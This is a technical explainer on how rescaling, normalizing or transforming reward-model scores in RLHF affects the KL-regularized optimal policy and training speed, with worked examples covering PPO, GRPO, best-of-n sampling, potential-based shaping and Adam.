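# Reward scaling, normalization and monotone transformations in RLHF: effects on the optimal policy and on training speed

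## How the reward score enters RLHF training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, which is a single number. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. During this training, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the score only approximates what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how optimizing the score too strongly can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language or neatly presented mathematics with wrong results.

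Before the language model learns from the score, many training programs rescale it, subtract an average, compress it with a nonlinear function, or compare it with the scores of other answers to the same question. Two teams with the same reward model and the same penalty can end up with different language models if only one of them divides the score by its standard deviation.

### From comparisons to a score

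Write x for the prompt (the question), y for an answer and r(x,y) for the score. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by adding a small layer that outputs one number. They then train it to minimize −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)), where y_c is the answer the person chose and y_r is the one they rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score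 differences.

The preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 3 from every answer to another does not change the predicted preferences. For any function c of the prompt, r(x,y) and r(x,y) + c(x) fit the comparisons equally well, so comparison data cannot determine which one the network learns. Training on numerical ratings removes this ambiguity, because the loss then includes the distance between a prompt's average score and its average rating.

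Even when the loss doesn't determine a reward model's offset for each prompt, that offset can carry information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) kept the highest-scoring 30% of a pool of answers to many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. Human ratings of the kept answers fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest fall was for a model trained on pairwise preferences, whose offsets had apparently captured some information about which prompts attract good answers. The offset doesn't affect a choice among answers to one prompt, because it cancels.

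The comparisons affect the scale of the scores, because doubling every score changes the predictions (73% becomes 88%). The resulting scale depends on the training run. Widening the gap between two scores from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 if the network already ranks the pair correctly, but raises it from 2.13 to 4.02 if the network ranks the pair wrongly. Training therefore tends to produce wider gaps when the comparisons are consistent than when they are noisy. The scale also depends on the length of training (most developers stop after one pass over the data to avoid overfitting, Lambert reports) and on the loss function. Meta's Llama 2, for example, added a margin to the loss, which requires a wider gap where annotators rated one answer as much better. Two reward models can thus rank every set of answers identically but differ in spread, the standard deviation of the scores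 for a given policy's answers to one prompt.

### The objective and its optimum

The language model in training is the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model. For each prompt, training aims to maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the average E taken over answers that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy shifts towards answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β, a positive number, sets the price of that shift.

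This problem has an exact solution. Define

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π⋆/π_ref) + β log Z. Put that in place of r in the objective, and π_ref cancels:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so π⋆ is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

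For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Weight at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | 0.037 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | 0.163 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.801 |

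Each answer's weight is its reference probability times e^(r/β). At β = 1 the weights add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing them by Z gives the optimal policy. That policy has an average score of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, for a total of 1.03. The reference policy's total is 0.70. Always giving the top-scoring answer, C, has a score of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. Halving β moves far more probability onto C. Doubling every score at β = 1 has exactly the same effect on the policy, because r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β.

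Training may not reach π⋆. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that the common algorithms optimize surrogate objectives that only approximate the KL-regularized objective. According to Lambert, many developers who adapted RLHF code to reasoning tasks with checkable answers have switched off the KL penalty, and the formula for π⋆ does not apply without it.

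### Why an advantage multiplies the gradient

Nobody can set a language model's probabilities to π⋆ directly, because Z(x) runs over every possible text. Training instead nudges the model's weights, θ, in small steps that raise the objective. Let R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) be the net reward, the score after the KL charge. The objective is then the sum of π(y|x)·R(x,y) over all answers. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the gradient of the objective is

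∇J = E[R(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

This is the policy gradient. (R also depends on π, but that dependence only adds the gradient of a sum of probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1.) The factor ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the weights to make answer y more probable, and the number in front sets how far to move and whether forwards or backwards. An algorithm can estimate the average from a few sampled answers.

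With raw rewards the estimate is very noisy. If the three answers scored 100, 101 and 102, each sampled answer would get a large push upwards, and A's push would be almost as strong as C's. The pushes balance out only over many samples. Subtracting a baseline b, which can be any number that does not depend on the answer, removes much of this noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged, again because the probabilities sum to 1. The difference R − b is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. In the three-answer example, the expected score at the start of training is 0.7, so the advantages are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. At π⋆ the net rewards of A, B and C are all 1.027, so every advantage is zero and so is the average update.

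### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) computes an advantage for every token (a word or piece of a word) using a critic, an additional network that predicts at each token how much net reward is still to come. The steps below follow Lambert's *Lecture 4*, with invented numbers.

Suppose the policy writes a three-token answer, the reward model returns 2.0 and β is 0.1. PPO adds the score to the last token's reward and subtracts β times log(π/π_ref) from every token's reward. If the three logarithms are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, the token rewards are −0.05, +0.02 and 1.90. The second reward is positive because the policy gives that token less probability than the reference policy does. Suppose the critic's predictions before the three tokens are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The temporal-difference error at each token is its reward plus the next prediction minus the current one, with the prediction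 after the last token set to 0. The errors are 0.05, 0.22 and 0.40. PPO then works backwards, adding to each error 0.95 times the advantage of the next token, which gives advantages of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.40. This procedure is called generalized advantage estimation.

Subtracting the critic's predictions has already removed most of the score. Many implementations then whiten the advantages by subtracting their batch mean and dividing by their batch standard deviation. With a batch mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.50, advantages of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.40 become 1.04, 1.00 and 0.60.

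Finally, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the answer. Once that ratio is more than about 0.1 to 0.2 away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the gradient for that token drops to zero. This clipping limits how much the policy can change on one batch of answers. If a run takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is still 1, so clipping has no effect and each token's gradient is proportional to its advantage.

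DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group with scores 0, 1, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the answer that scored 2 has an advantage of 1.41. Every token in that answer receives the same advantage. GRPO usually leaves the KL penalty out of the advantage and adds it to the loss as a separate term, β times the divergence at each token.

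When PPO whitens its advantages, they already include the KL penalty, so the division rescales the score and the penalty together. GRPO divides only the score and leaves the KL term unchanged. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), like PPO, first subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, but it then subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide.

### Where a score can change on its way to the weights

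Developers can change the reward score, or how strongly it affects the weight update, at eight or more points between the reward model and the update.

| Place | What can happen there | KL cost already included? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | Loss, margins and length of training set the gaps; rating targets also set the offsets | No |
| Reward model output | Multiplying, shifting, clipping, passing through a sigmoid or quantile function, merging several scores into one | No |
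| Scores across the batch | Whitening | No |
| Scores within one prompt | Subtracting the group mean, dividing by the group standard deviation | No in GRPO; yes in RLOO, which only subtracts |
| Joining score and KL cost | Choice of β, fixed or adjusted during training | It enters here |
| Critic (PPO) | Subtracting the predicted reward; rescaling the critic's targets | Yes |
| Advantages across the batch | Whitening | Yes in PPO |
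| Loss and optimizer | Clipping, averaging over tokens, learning rate | Yes |

The fifth row can hide a change made in an earlier row. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. If the score is rescaled, this adjustment changes β in response. Lambert writes that most modern implementations keep β fixed, and these do not correct for the rescaling.

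The names of these operations don't reliably indicate what they do. Lambert uses "reward normalization" for mapping scores to the range from 0 to 1, but "normalization" can also mean GRPO's step of subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. When reading a configuration file, it is safer to check which number the code subtracts, which number it divides by, which answers it uses to compute them, and whether the reward already includes the KL penalty.

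For any of these transformations, a developer needs to know whether it changes the final policy, the speed of training, or both.

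## Working out what a transformation leaves unchanged

The formula for the optimal policy π⋆ gives a test that works for any transformation of the score. Take two answers to the same prompt and divide the optimal probability of one by that of the other. The sum Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π⋆(y₁|x) / π⋆(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · e^((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))/β)

The optimal policy depends on the scores only through the difference between two answers' scores, divided by β. A transformation therefore leaves the optimum unchanged if and only if it preserves this quantity for every pair of answers to every prompt.

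Suppose u is the transformed score and β′ is the coefficient that goes with it. The old and new setups have the same optimum exactly when

u(x,y) = (β′/β) · r(x,y) + c(x)

for some function c of the prompt. To see why, suppose the gaps match. Then u/β′ − r/β has the same value for every answer to a prompt, and β′ times that value is c(x). In the other direction, c(x) cancels from every gap. The test assumes that the reference policy gives every answer some probability, however small.

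Checking only whether π⋆ changes assumes that training reaches π⋆ on every prompt, and real training stops short of that. A transformation that multiplies the whole objective by a positive number and adds a constant preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the optimum, so the best policy a given network can reach stays the best.

### Adding a number that depends only on the prompt

Adding 100 to every score turns 0, 1 and 2 into 100, 101 and 102. The gaps are still 1, so the optimum is the same. The shift can also differ between prompts. A policy's probabilities add up to one, so a shift of c(x) raises every policy's average score on prompt x by exactly c(x). This transformation therefore passes the stricter test as well.

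A shift that depends on the answer changes the reward gaps between answers. For example, a bonus of 0.01 per token adds 1 to a 100-token answer and 3 to a 300-token answer, which changes the gap between them by 2.

Reinforcement learning researchers worked out a version of this rule for step-by-step rewards long before RLHF. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step, and a developer may add extra rewards to guide it. These extra rewards can teach the agent unintended behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

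*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed how to add guiding rewards without changing the optimal policy. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Moving from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. A step towards the goal earns a bonus and the step back loses it, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

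For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is a step. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a whole answer add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, because the potentials in between cancel. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential must be zero wherever an episode can end. The extra rewards then total −Φ(x), a shift that depends only on the prompt x.

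PPO's temporal-difference errors have this form, with the critic's prediction as the potential. In the three-token example they add up to 0.67, the answer's total net reward (1.87) minus the critic's prediction at the start (1.2). According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the true expected future reward under the best policy, which is close to what a critic is trained to predict.

### Multiplying the score

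For a positive number a,

a · E[r] − β · KL = a · (E[r] − (β/a) · KL)

Multiplying the score by a positive constant *a* gives the same ranking of policies as keeping the raw score and changing the coefficient from β to β/*a*. If a developer divides the scores by a standard deviation of 4 and leaves β at 0.1, the effective β is 0.4. Dividing β by 4 as well restores the original balance.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as a prior belief about which answers to give, e^(r/β) as evidence, and π⋆ as the updated belief. Doubling r squares the evidence, as if the same observation had arrived twice. Adding a constant to r multiplies the evidence for every answer by the same factor, so the updated belief stays the same. They note in an appendix that β "can be absorbed into r". They also admit that the Bayesian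 view so far offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

Some objectives contain a multiplier that is easy to miss. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) writes the objective as (1 − β) times the score minus β times the KL divergence. Dividing by 1 − β gives an effective KL coefficient of β/(1 − β). At β = 0.05 the effective coefficient is 0.053, so the difference hardly matters, but at β = 0.5 it is 1, twice β.

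A multiplier a(x) that varies by prompt gives each prompt its own effective β, equal to β/a(x). Suppose two prompts both have the three answers from the earlier example, and a developer doubles the scores on the first and halves them on the second. At β = 1, the optimal probability of the top answer, C, rises from 0.529 to 0.801 on the first prompt and falls to 0.353 on the second. No single β applied to the raw scores gives both results. Per-prompt normalization, as in GRPO, uses a multiplier of this kind.

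When prompts compete for the same model weights, the multiplier also affects the trade-off between them. The objective for one prompt is a(x) · (E[r] − (β/a(x)) · KL), so a prompt with a larger multiplier has a weaker penalty and counts for more in the total. Multiplying β by a(x) on each prompt restores the original penalty, but prompts with larger multipliers still count for more.

### Nonlinear increasing functions

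Squaring keeps the order of non-negative scores and turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 4. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 to 0.041, 0.067 and 0.892.

No value of β gives the raw scores the same optimal policy as the transformed scores. The transformation leaves the gap between A and B at 1, which would require β = 1, but widens the gap between B and C from 1 to 3, which would require β = 1/3. By the same argument, the two optimal policies match at some β only if the transformed scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the raw ones.

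Rewards with only two values are an exception, and they are common in tasks with checkable answers, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. A straight line passes through any two points, so every increasing function of these scores is equivalent to a multiplier and a shift. Applying one only changes the effective β.

When scores have many levels, the function g multiplies the gap between two nearly equal scores close to r by its slope at r, g′(r). The effective β near r is then β/g′(r). A function that flattens at high scores, such as the log-sigmoid, therefore makes the penalty relatively stronger among answers that already score well.

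A nonlinear function also makes the reward model's arbitrary offset matter. If the reward model had learned scores of 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the gaps after squaring would be 3 and 5 instead of 1 and 3, and the optimal probability of C would be 0.989 instead of 0.892. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and remove the offset by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt before applying their function.

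Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general result that agrees with these cases. They study an objective that rewards a policy for staying random, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference policy that gives all actions equal probability. With the coefficient fixed, only two kinds of change to the reward are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. One is potential-based shaping, and the other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Multiplying the reward or applying a nonlinear function to it can therefore change the optimal policy.

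### Switching off the KL penalty

When β = 0, no penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because the objective does not reward variety.

The optimum is now much easier to preserve. If C has the highest score, applying any strictly increasing function keeps it highest. The order of the other answers doesn't matter either, since changing the scores of A, B and C from 0, 1 and 2 to 1, 0 and 2 still leaves C highest. A function with a flat section can make other policies optimal too. For example, capping scores at 1 gives B and C the same score, so always answering B becomes optimal.

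This seems to conflict with the 1999 paper, in which Ng and colleagues proved that any change other than a positive linear transformation or a potential-based reward may produce a suboptimal policy. Their theorem covers changes that must be safe in every environment, including random ones, and they allow for exceptions when more is known about the environment. Here the environment is simple, because the policy writes one answer and the answer receives a fixed score. Skalse and colleagues characterize the much larger set of changes that are safe in one known environment.

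Two facts about real training can break the rule for increasing functions.

**Scores may be noisy.** A language model judge can score the same answer differently from call to call, and the result of a task that uses outside tools can vary from run to run. Suppose answer A always scores 2, while answer B scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so A is optimal. After squaring, A always scores 4, and B scores 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. B is now optimal, even though squaring kept the individual scores in the same order.

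Squaring scores and then averaging them generally gives a different result from averaging first and then squaring. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a shift preserves the ranking of average scores, because the average of a·r + c is a times the average of r, plus c. Skalse and colleagues note an old result from the theory of decisions under risk, that positive affine transformations of the utility function, and no others, preserve preferences between lotteries. If the noise comes from the judge, a developer can avoid the problem by averaging several calls before applying the function. In the example, that gives 2² = 4 for A and 1.5² = 2.25 for B, so A stays ahead.

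Suppose a policy can answer briefly or in detail. On prompt 1, the brief answer scores 2 and the detailed one 0. On prompt 2, the brief answer scores 2 and the detailed one 3. If the policy can treat the prompts separately, it should be brief on prompt 1 and detailed on prompt 2. Squaring the scores does not change this.

Now suppose the policy has to use one style for both prompts. The brief style averages 2 and the detailed style 1.5. Squaring the scores changes the averages to 4 and 4.5, so the detailed style becomes better. A multiplier that varies by prompt can also change which style is better. Multiplying only the scores on prompt 2 by 4 gives the brief style an average of 5 and the detailed style 6. Shifting the scores on one prompt doesn't change which style is better, because it moves both averages equally. For example, subtracting 2 from the scores on prompt 2 lowers both averages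 by 1.

A real language model falls between these two policies. It can adapt its style to the prompt, but every update from one prompt also changes its answers to others. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, since practical algorithms may not find the best one. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant preserves this ranking, as does adding a shift that depends only on the prompt, but other increasing functions generally do not.

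### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection uses a reward model without training the policy. The reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them doesn't change it. With n = 4 in the three-answer example, the system returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.063, 0.347 and 0.590, whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 4. This holds even when the scores are noisy, provided that each answer gets one score and the function is applied to that score.

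The invariance holds within a prompt. But when answers to many prompts are selected together, as in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's work, each prompt's offset affects which answers are kept.

Best-of-n is still closely related to the KL-regularized objective. Any particular long text is very unlikely, so the same answer will almost never turn up twice among the n. Let F(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower than y. For the system to return y, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The probability is therefore about

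n · π_ref(y|x) · F(y)^(n−1)

Since F^(n−1) equals e^((n−1)·log F), this is the formula for π⋆ with log F in place of the score and β = 1/(n−1). Best-of-n therefore behaves like RLHF on a score that depends only on how answers rank. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each score with the share of reference answers that it beats, and shows that KL-regularized training on the logarithm of that share recovers the objective of methods that train a policy to imitate best-of-n. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) describes one such method and notes that applying any strictly increasing function to the reward does not affect it.

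Training on ranks gives the same result whatever increasing transformation was applied to the scores earlier. But converting scores to ranks is itself nonlinear, so the optimal policy differs from the one for the raw scores.

A softer version of best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score, so the result again depends on the scale of the scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the method's average reward approaches that of π⋆ with a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

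The difference matters for experiments because researchers often use best-of-n in place of reinforcement learning to save compute. An experiment that uses only best-of-n cannot detect the effect of an increasing transformation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats its best-of-n tests with answers reweighted by the formula for π⋆. The reweighted tests would detect a change in the score's scale or shape.

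The table collects the results. The columns for β = 0 assume fixed scores and independent prompts unless the heading says otherwise.

| Transformation | Optimum with β > 0 | Optimum with β = 0 | β = 0, noisy scores | β = 0, shared weights | Best-of-n choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant or a prompt-only shift c(x) | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential-based shaping, zero at the end | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
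| Multiply by a > 0 | Same as raw score with β/a | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply by a(x) > 0 | Same as raw score with β/a(x) on each prompt | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Strictly increasing nonlinear function | Changes; with only two score levels, equivalent to a new β | Same | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Increasing function with flat sections | Changes | Can add tied answers | Can change | Can change | Can depend on how ties are broken |
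| Bonus that depends on the answer | Changes | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

### The same optimum can come with different training

Two setups with the same optimal policy can still learn at different speeds. Ng and colleagues reported that well-chosen potentials substantially reduced learning time. In one test, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal in the opposite corner, and the potential was a distance-based estimate of the penalties it would still receive on the way. Wiewiora explained part of this speedup in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many algorithms keep a running estimate, the Q-value, of the total reward that will follow each action. Wiewiora proved that adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as leaving the rewards alone and starting from different Q-values, so a good potential gives the learner a better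 starting guess.

In RLHF, doubling both the score and β leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but doubles the objective and its gradient. With plain gradient steps and the same learning rate, each update is twice as large.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a case in which the path training took also affected quality. In a reference reset, the developer replaces the reference policy with the current policy and continues training. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds at coefficient β multiply the starting probabilities by e^(r/β) k times, which gives the same result as one round at β/k. Two rounds at β = 1, for example, end at the optimum for β = 0.5. In the experiments, the reward model's scores matched this prediction, but the true reward, which the policy did not train on, was significantly higher with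 resets than with a lower β. The formula for the optimum cannot explain that gap, so it must come from how training moved towards the optimum.

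## Setting the reward's scale against the KL penalty

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the penalty coefficient β only through the ratio r/β, so a β of 0.05 can be a strong penalty with one reward model and a negligible one with another. Choosing β therefore requires knowing how widely the scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two formulas give the rise in score and the drift from the reference policy for any spread and any β.

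### How far the optimal policy moves

Suppose the reference policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores with mean m and spread s. The share of answers with a score near r is then proportional to e^(−(r−m)²/(2s²)). The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), which adds r/β to the exponent. Completing the square gives

−(r − m)²/(2s²) + r/β = −(r − m − s²/β)²/(2s²) + constant

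The optimal policy's scores therefore follow a bell curve of the same width, with a mean that is higher by s²/β. The ratio π⋆/π_ref depends on an answer only through its score, so the KL divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two bell curves. For curves of equal width, that is the squared shift divided by 2s². This gives

gain in score = s²/β

KL divergence = s²/(2β²)

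With s = 1 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gains 2 points of score at a KL divergence of 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a developer doubles every score and keeps β at 0.5, s becomes 2 and the divergence rises to 8 nats. The gain is 8 points on the doubled scale, or 4 on the original, so doubling the improvement quadruples the divergence.

Dividing the gain by s gives s/β, which equals √(2 · KL). The average answer scores 2 spreads above the reference policy's mean at 2 nats and 4 spreads above at 8 nats. The reference policy produces an answer scoring at least 4 spreads above its mean about once in 32,000 attempts. The reward model's training comparisons probably contain very few such answers, so its scores for them are less reliable.

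The scores in the three-answer example from the first section aren't normally distributed, but we can still use them to check the formulas. Their variance under the reference policy is 0.61. At β = 1 the formulas predict a gain of 0.61 and a divergence of 0.31 nats, and the exact values are 0.65 and 0.32. At β = 0.5 they predict 1.22 for both, but the exact gain is 1.06 and the exact divergence is 0.92 nats, because no answer scores above 2. The formulas are good approximations for any score distribution while s/β is small, but they become unreliable once the policy is close to the best answers available.

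### Swapping the reward model

Suppose a developer has tuned β to 0.5 with a reward model whose spread is 1, then replaces it with one trained for longer, whose spread is 2.5. If β stays at 0.5, its effective value on the old scale falls to 0.2, and the divergence at the optimum rises from 2 nats to 12.5. The new run may reach much higher scores or show more reward hacking, and the developer could easily attribute either result to the quality of the new reward model and overlook the weaker penalty. Raising β to 1.25 or dividing the new scores by 2.5 restores the original balance. For a fair comparison of the spreads, both reward models should score the same answers from the reference policy.

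*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) normalized reward scores in order to compare ordinary reward models with ones trained to resist adversarial inputs. Before training, the researchers ran the initial policy on all the training prompts and computed the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores on the policy's answers. They used these to normalize the scores, then ran each comparison at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02.

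A standard deviation over all prompts combines the variation among answers to the same prompt with the variation between the average scores of different prompts, and only the first affects the optimal policy. If half of the total variance lies between prompts, normalizing the total to 1 leaves a spread of 0.71 among answers to the same prompt. At β = 0.5, the KL divergence is then 1 nat instead of 2.

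*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap. It trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and normalized them to a common scale, but the average variance of the scores for one prompt still ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. According to the normal-distribution formula, the optimal policy for the model with the highest variance would diverge twice as far as the one for the model with the lowest, at the same β. A developer can measure this average directly by sampling several answers to each prompt, computing the variance of each prompt's scores, and averaging the variances.

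### Scaling the reward and β together

Multiplying the scores and β by the same number a leaves the optimal policy unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a. The effect on training depends on the optimizer and on any fixed constants in the program.

In plain gradient descent, tripling both the scores and β is equivalent to tripling the learning rate, so it speeds up learning if the learning rate was too low and can destabilize training if it was already high enough.

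Most RLHF programs use Adam or its variant AdamW instead. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of the squared gradient. Its step is

learning rate × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. Scaling the gradient by a factor a scales both the numerator and the square root by a, so a nearly cancels when the gradient is much larger than ε. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives an ε of 10⁻⁵. At that value, a steady gradient of 10⁻³ produces a step of 0.990 times the learning rate, and a tenfold increase in scale only raises it to 0.999. With a gradient of 10⁻⁶, the same increase raises the step from 0.09 to 0.5 times the learning rate.

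The small-gradient case can occur in practice. Llama 2's training also clipped gradients at 1.0. If the limit applied to the gradient's norm, as is usual, the root-mean-square gradient per weight could not exceed about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in the 7-billion-weight model or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ in the 70-billion-weight model. Both are close to the ε used in that training, so Adam would not have cancelled the scale completely. With the common default ε of 10⁻⁸, the cancellation would be nearly complete.

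Adam also needs time to adjust if the scale jumps during a run. Suppose a weight has a steady gradient that suddenly grows tenfold. With the common decay rates of 0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for the average squared gradient, Adam's steps grow to about five times normal within 17 updates and are still three times normal after 100. Llama 2's training used 0.95 for the squared-gradient rate, which limits the steps to about 1.1 times normal.

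Gradient-norm clipping also limits the effect of scale, because it shrinks the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and two batches produce gradients with norms of 0.4 and 2.0, which clipping turns into 0.4 and 1.0. If the developer multiplies the scores and β by 5, the raw norms become 2 and 10, and clipping reduces both to 1.0. The first batch's clipped gradient has grown by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5, and the second batch's hasn't changed, so the scaling has changed the batches' relative weight in training.

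PPO's critic learns to predict the net reward that follows by minimizing squared error. If rewards grow by a factor of a, the critic has to learn predictions that are a times larger. Adam still moves its weights by about the same amount per step, so this takes longer, and in the meantime the advantages contain larger errors. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) started the critic from the reward model's weights, and *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that this helped learning. The critic then begins with predictions on the reward model's scale, so if the program divides the reward model's scores by 4, the critic's initial predictions will be four times too large.

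The critic's loss also has a coefficient that sets its weight relative to the policy's loss. *REBEL* (2024) lists a coefficient of 0.1 for PPO in its summarization experiments. Once the critic has adapted to rewards that are a times larger, its squared error is about a² times larger, while the policy's loss is only a times larger. If the policy and critic share layers, or if one clipping threshold covers both gradients, the critic then accounts for a larger share of each update. Dividing the coefficient by a restores the proportion.

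When the scores are rescaled, any other fixed number compared with them has to be rescaled too. Clipping scores to between −5 and 5 almost never affects normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but it changes 21% of them if the scores are four times larger. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not contain a newline in the required place. The other scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so −1 was one standard deviation below average. Tripling only the reward model's scores would have reduced this to a third of a standard deviation. PPO's limit on the change in token probabilities does not involve the score, so it needs no adjustment.

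### When a larger reward speeds up learning

If a developer scales up the scores and leaves β alone, the penalty becomes relatively weaker. This has almost no effect at the start, because the policy still equals the reference policy and the penalty's gradient is zero. Later, when the policy has drifted far enough for the penalty to pull it back, the run with larger scores continues to a higher score and a larger KL divergence. Lowering β would do the same, apart from the effects of scale on the optimizer and the critic.

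Raising the scores and β together can speed up learning with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, or with Adam when its ε is large compared with the gradients. Changing the learning rate or ε directly is simpler.

Scaling the reward can't help if the gradient estimates are too noisy, because it multiplies the noise and the signal equally. Suppose the estimated gradient, measured along the direction that would improve the policy, averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1 across batches. About 46% of batches then push the policy the wrong way. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises the average to 1 and the standard deviation to 10, so the share stays at 46%. Using 100 times as many answers per batch instead reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the share to 16%.

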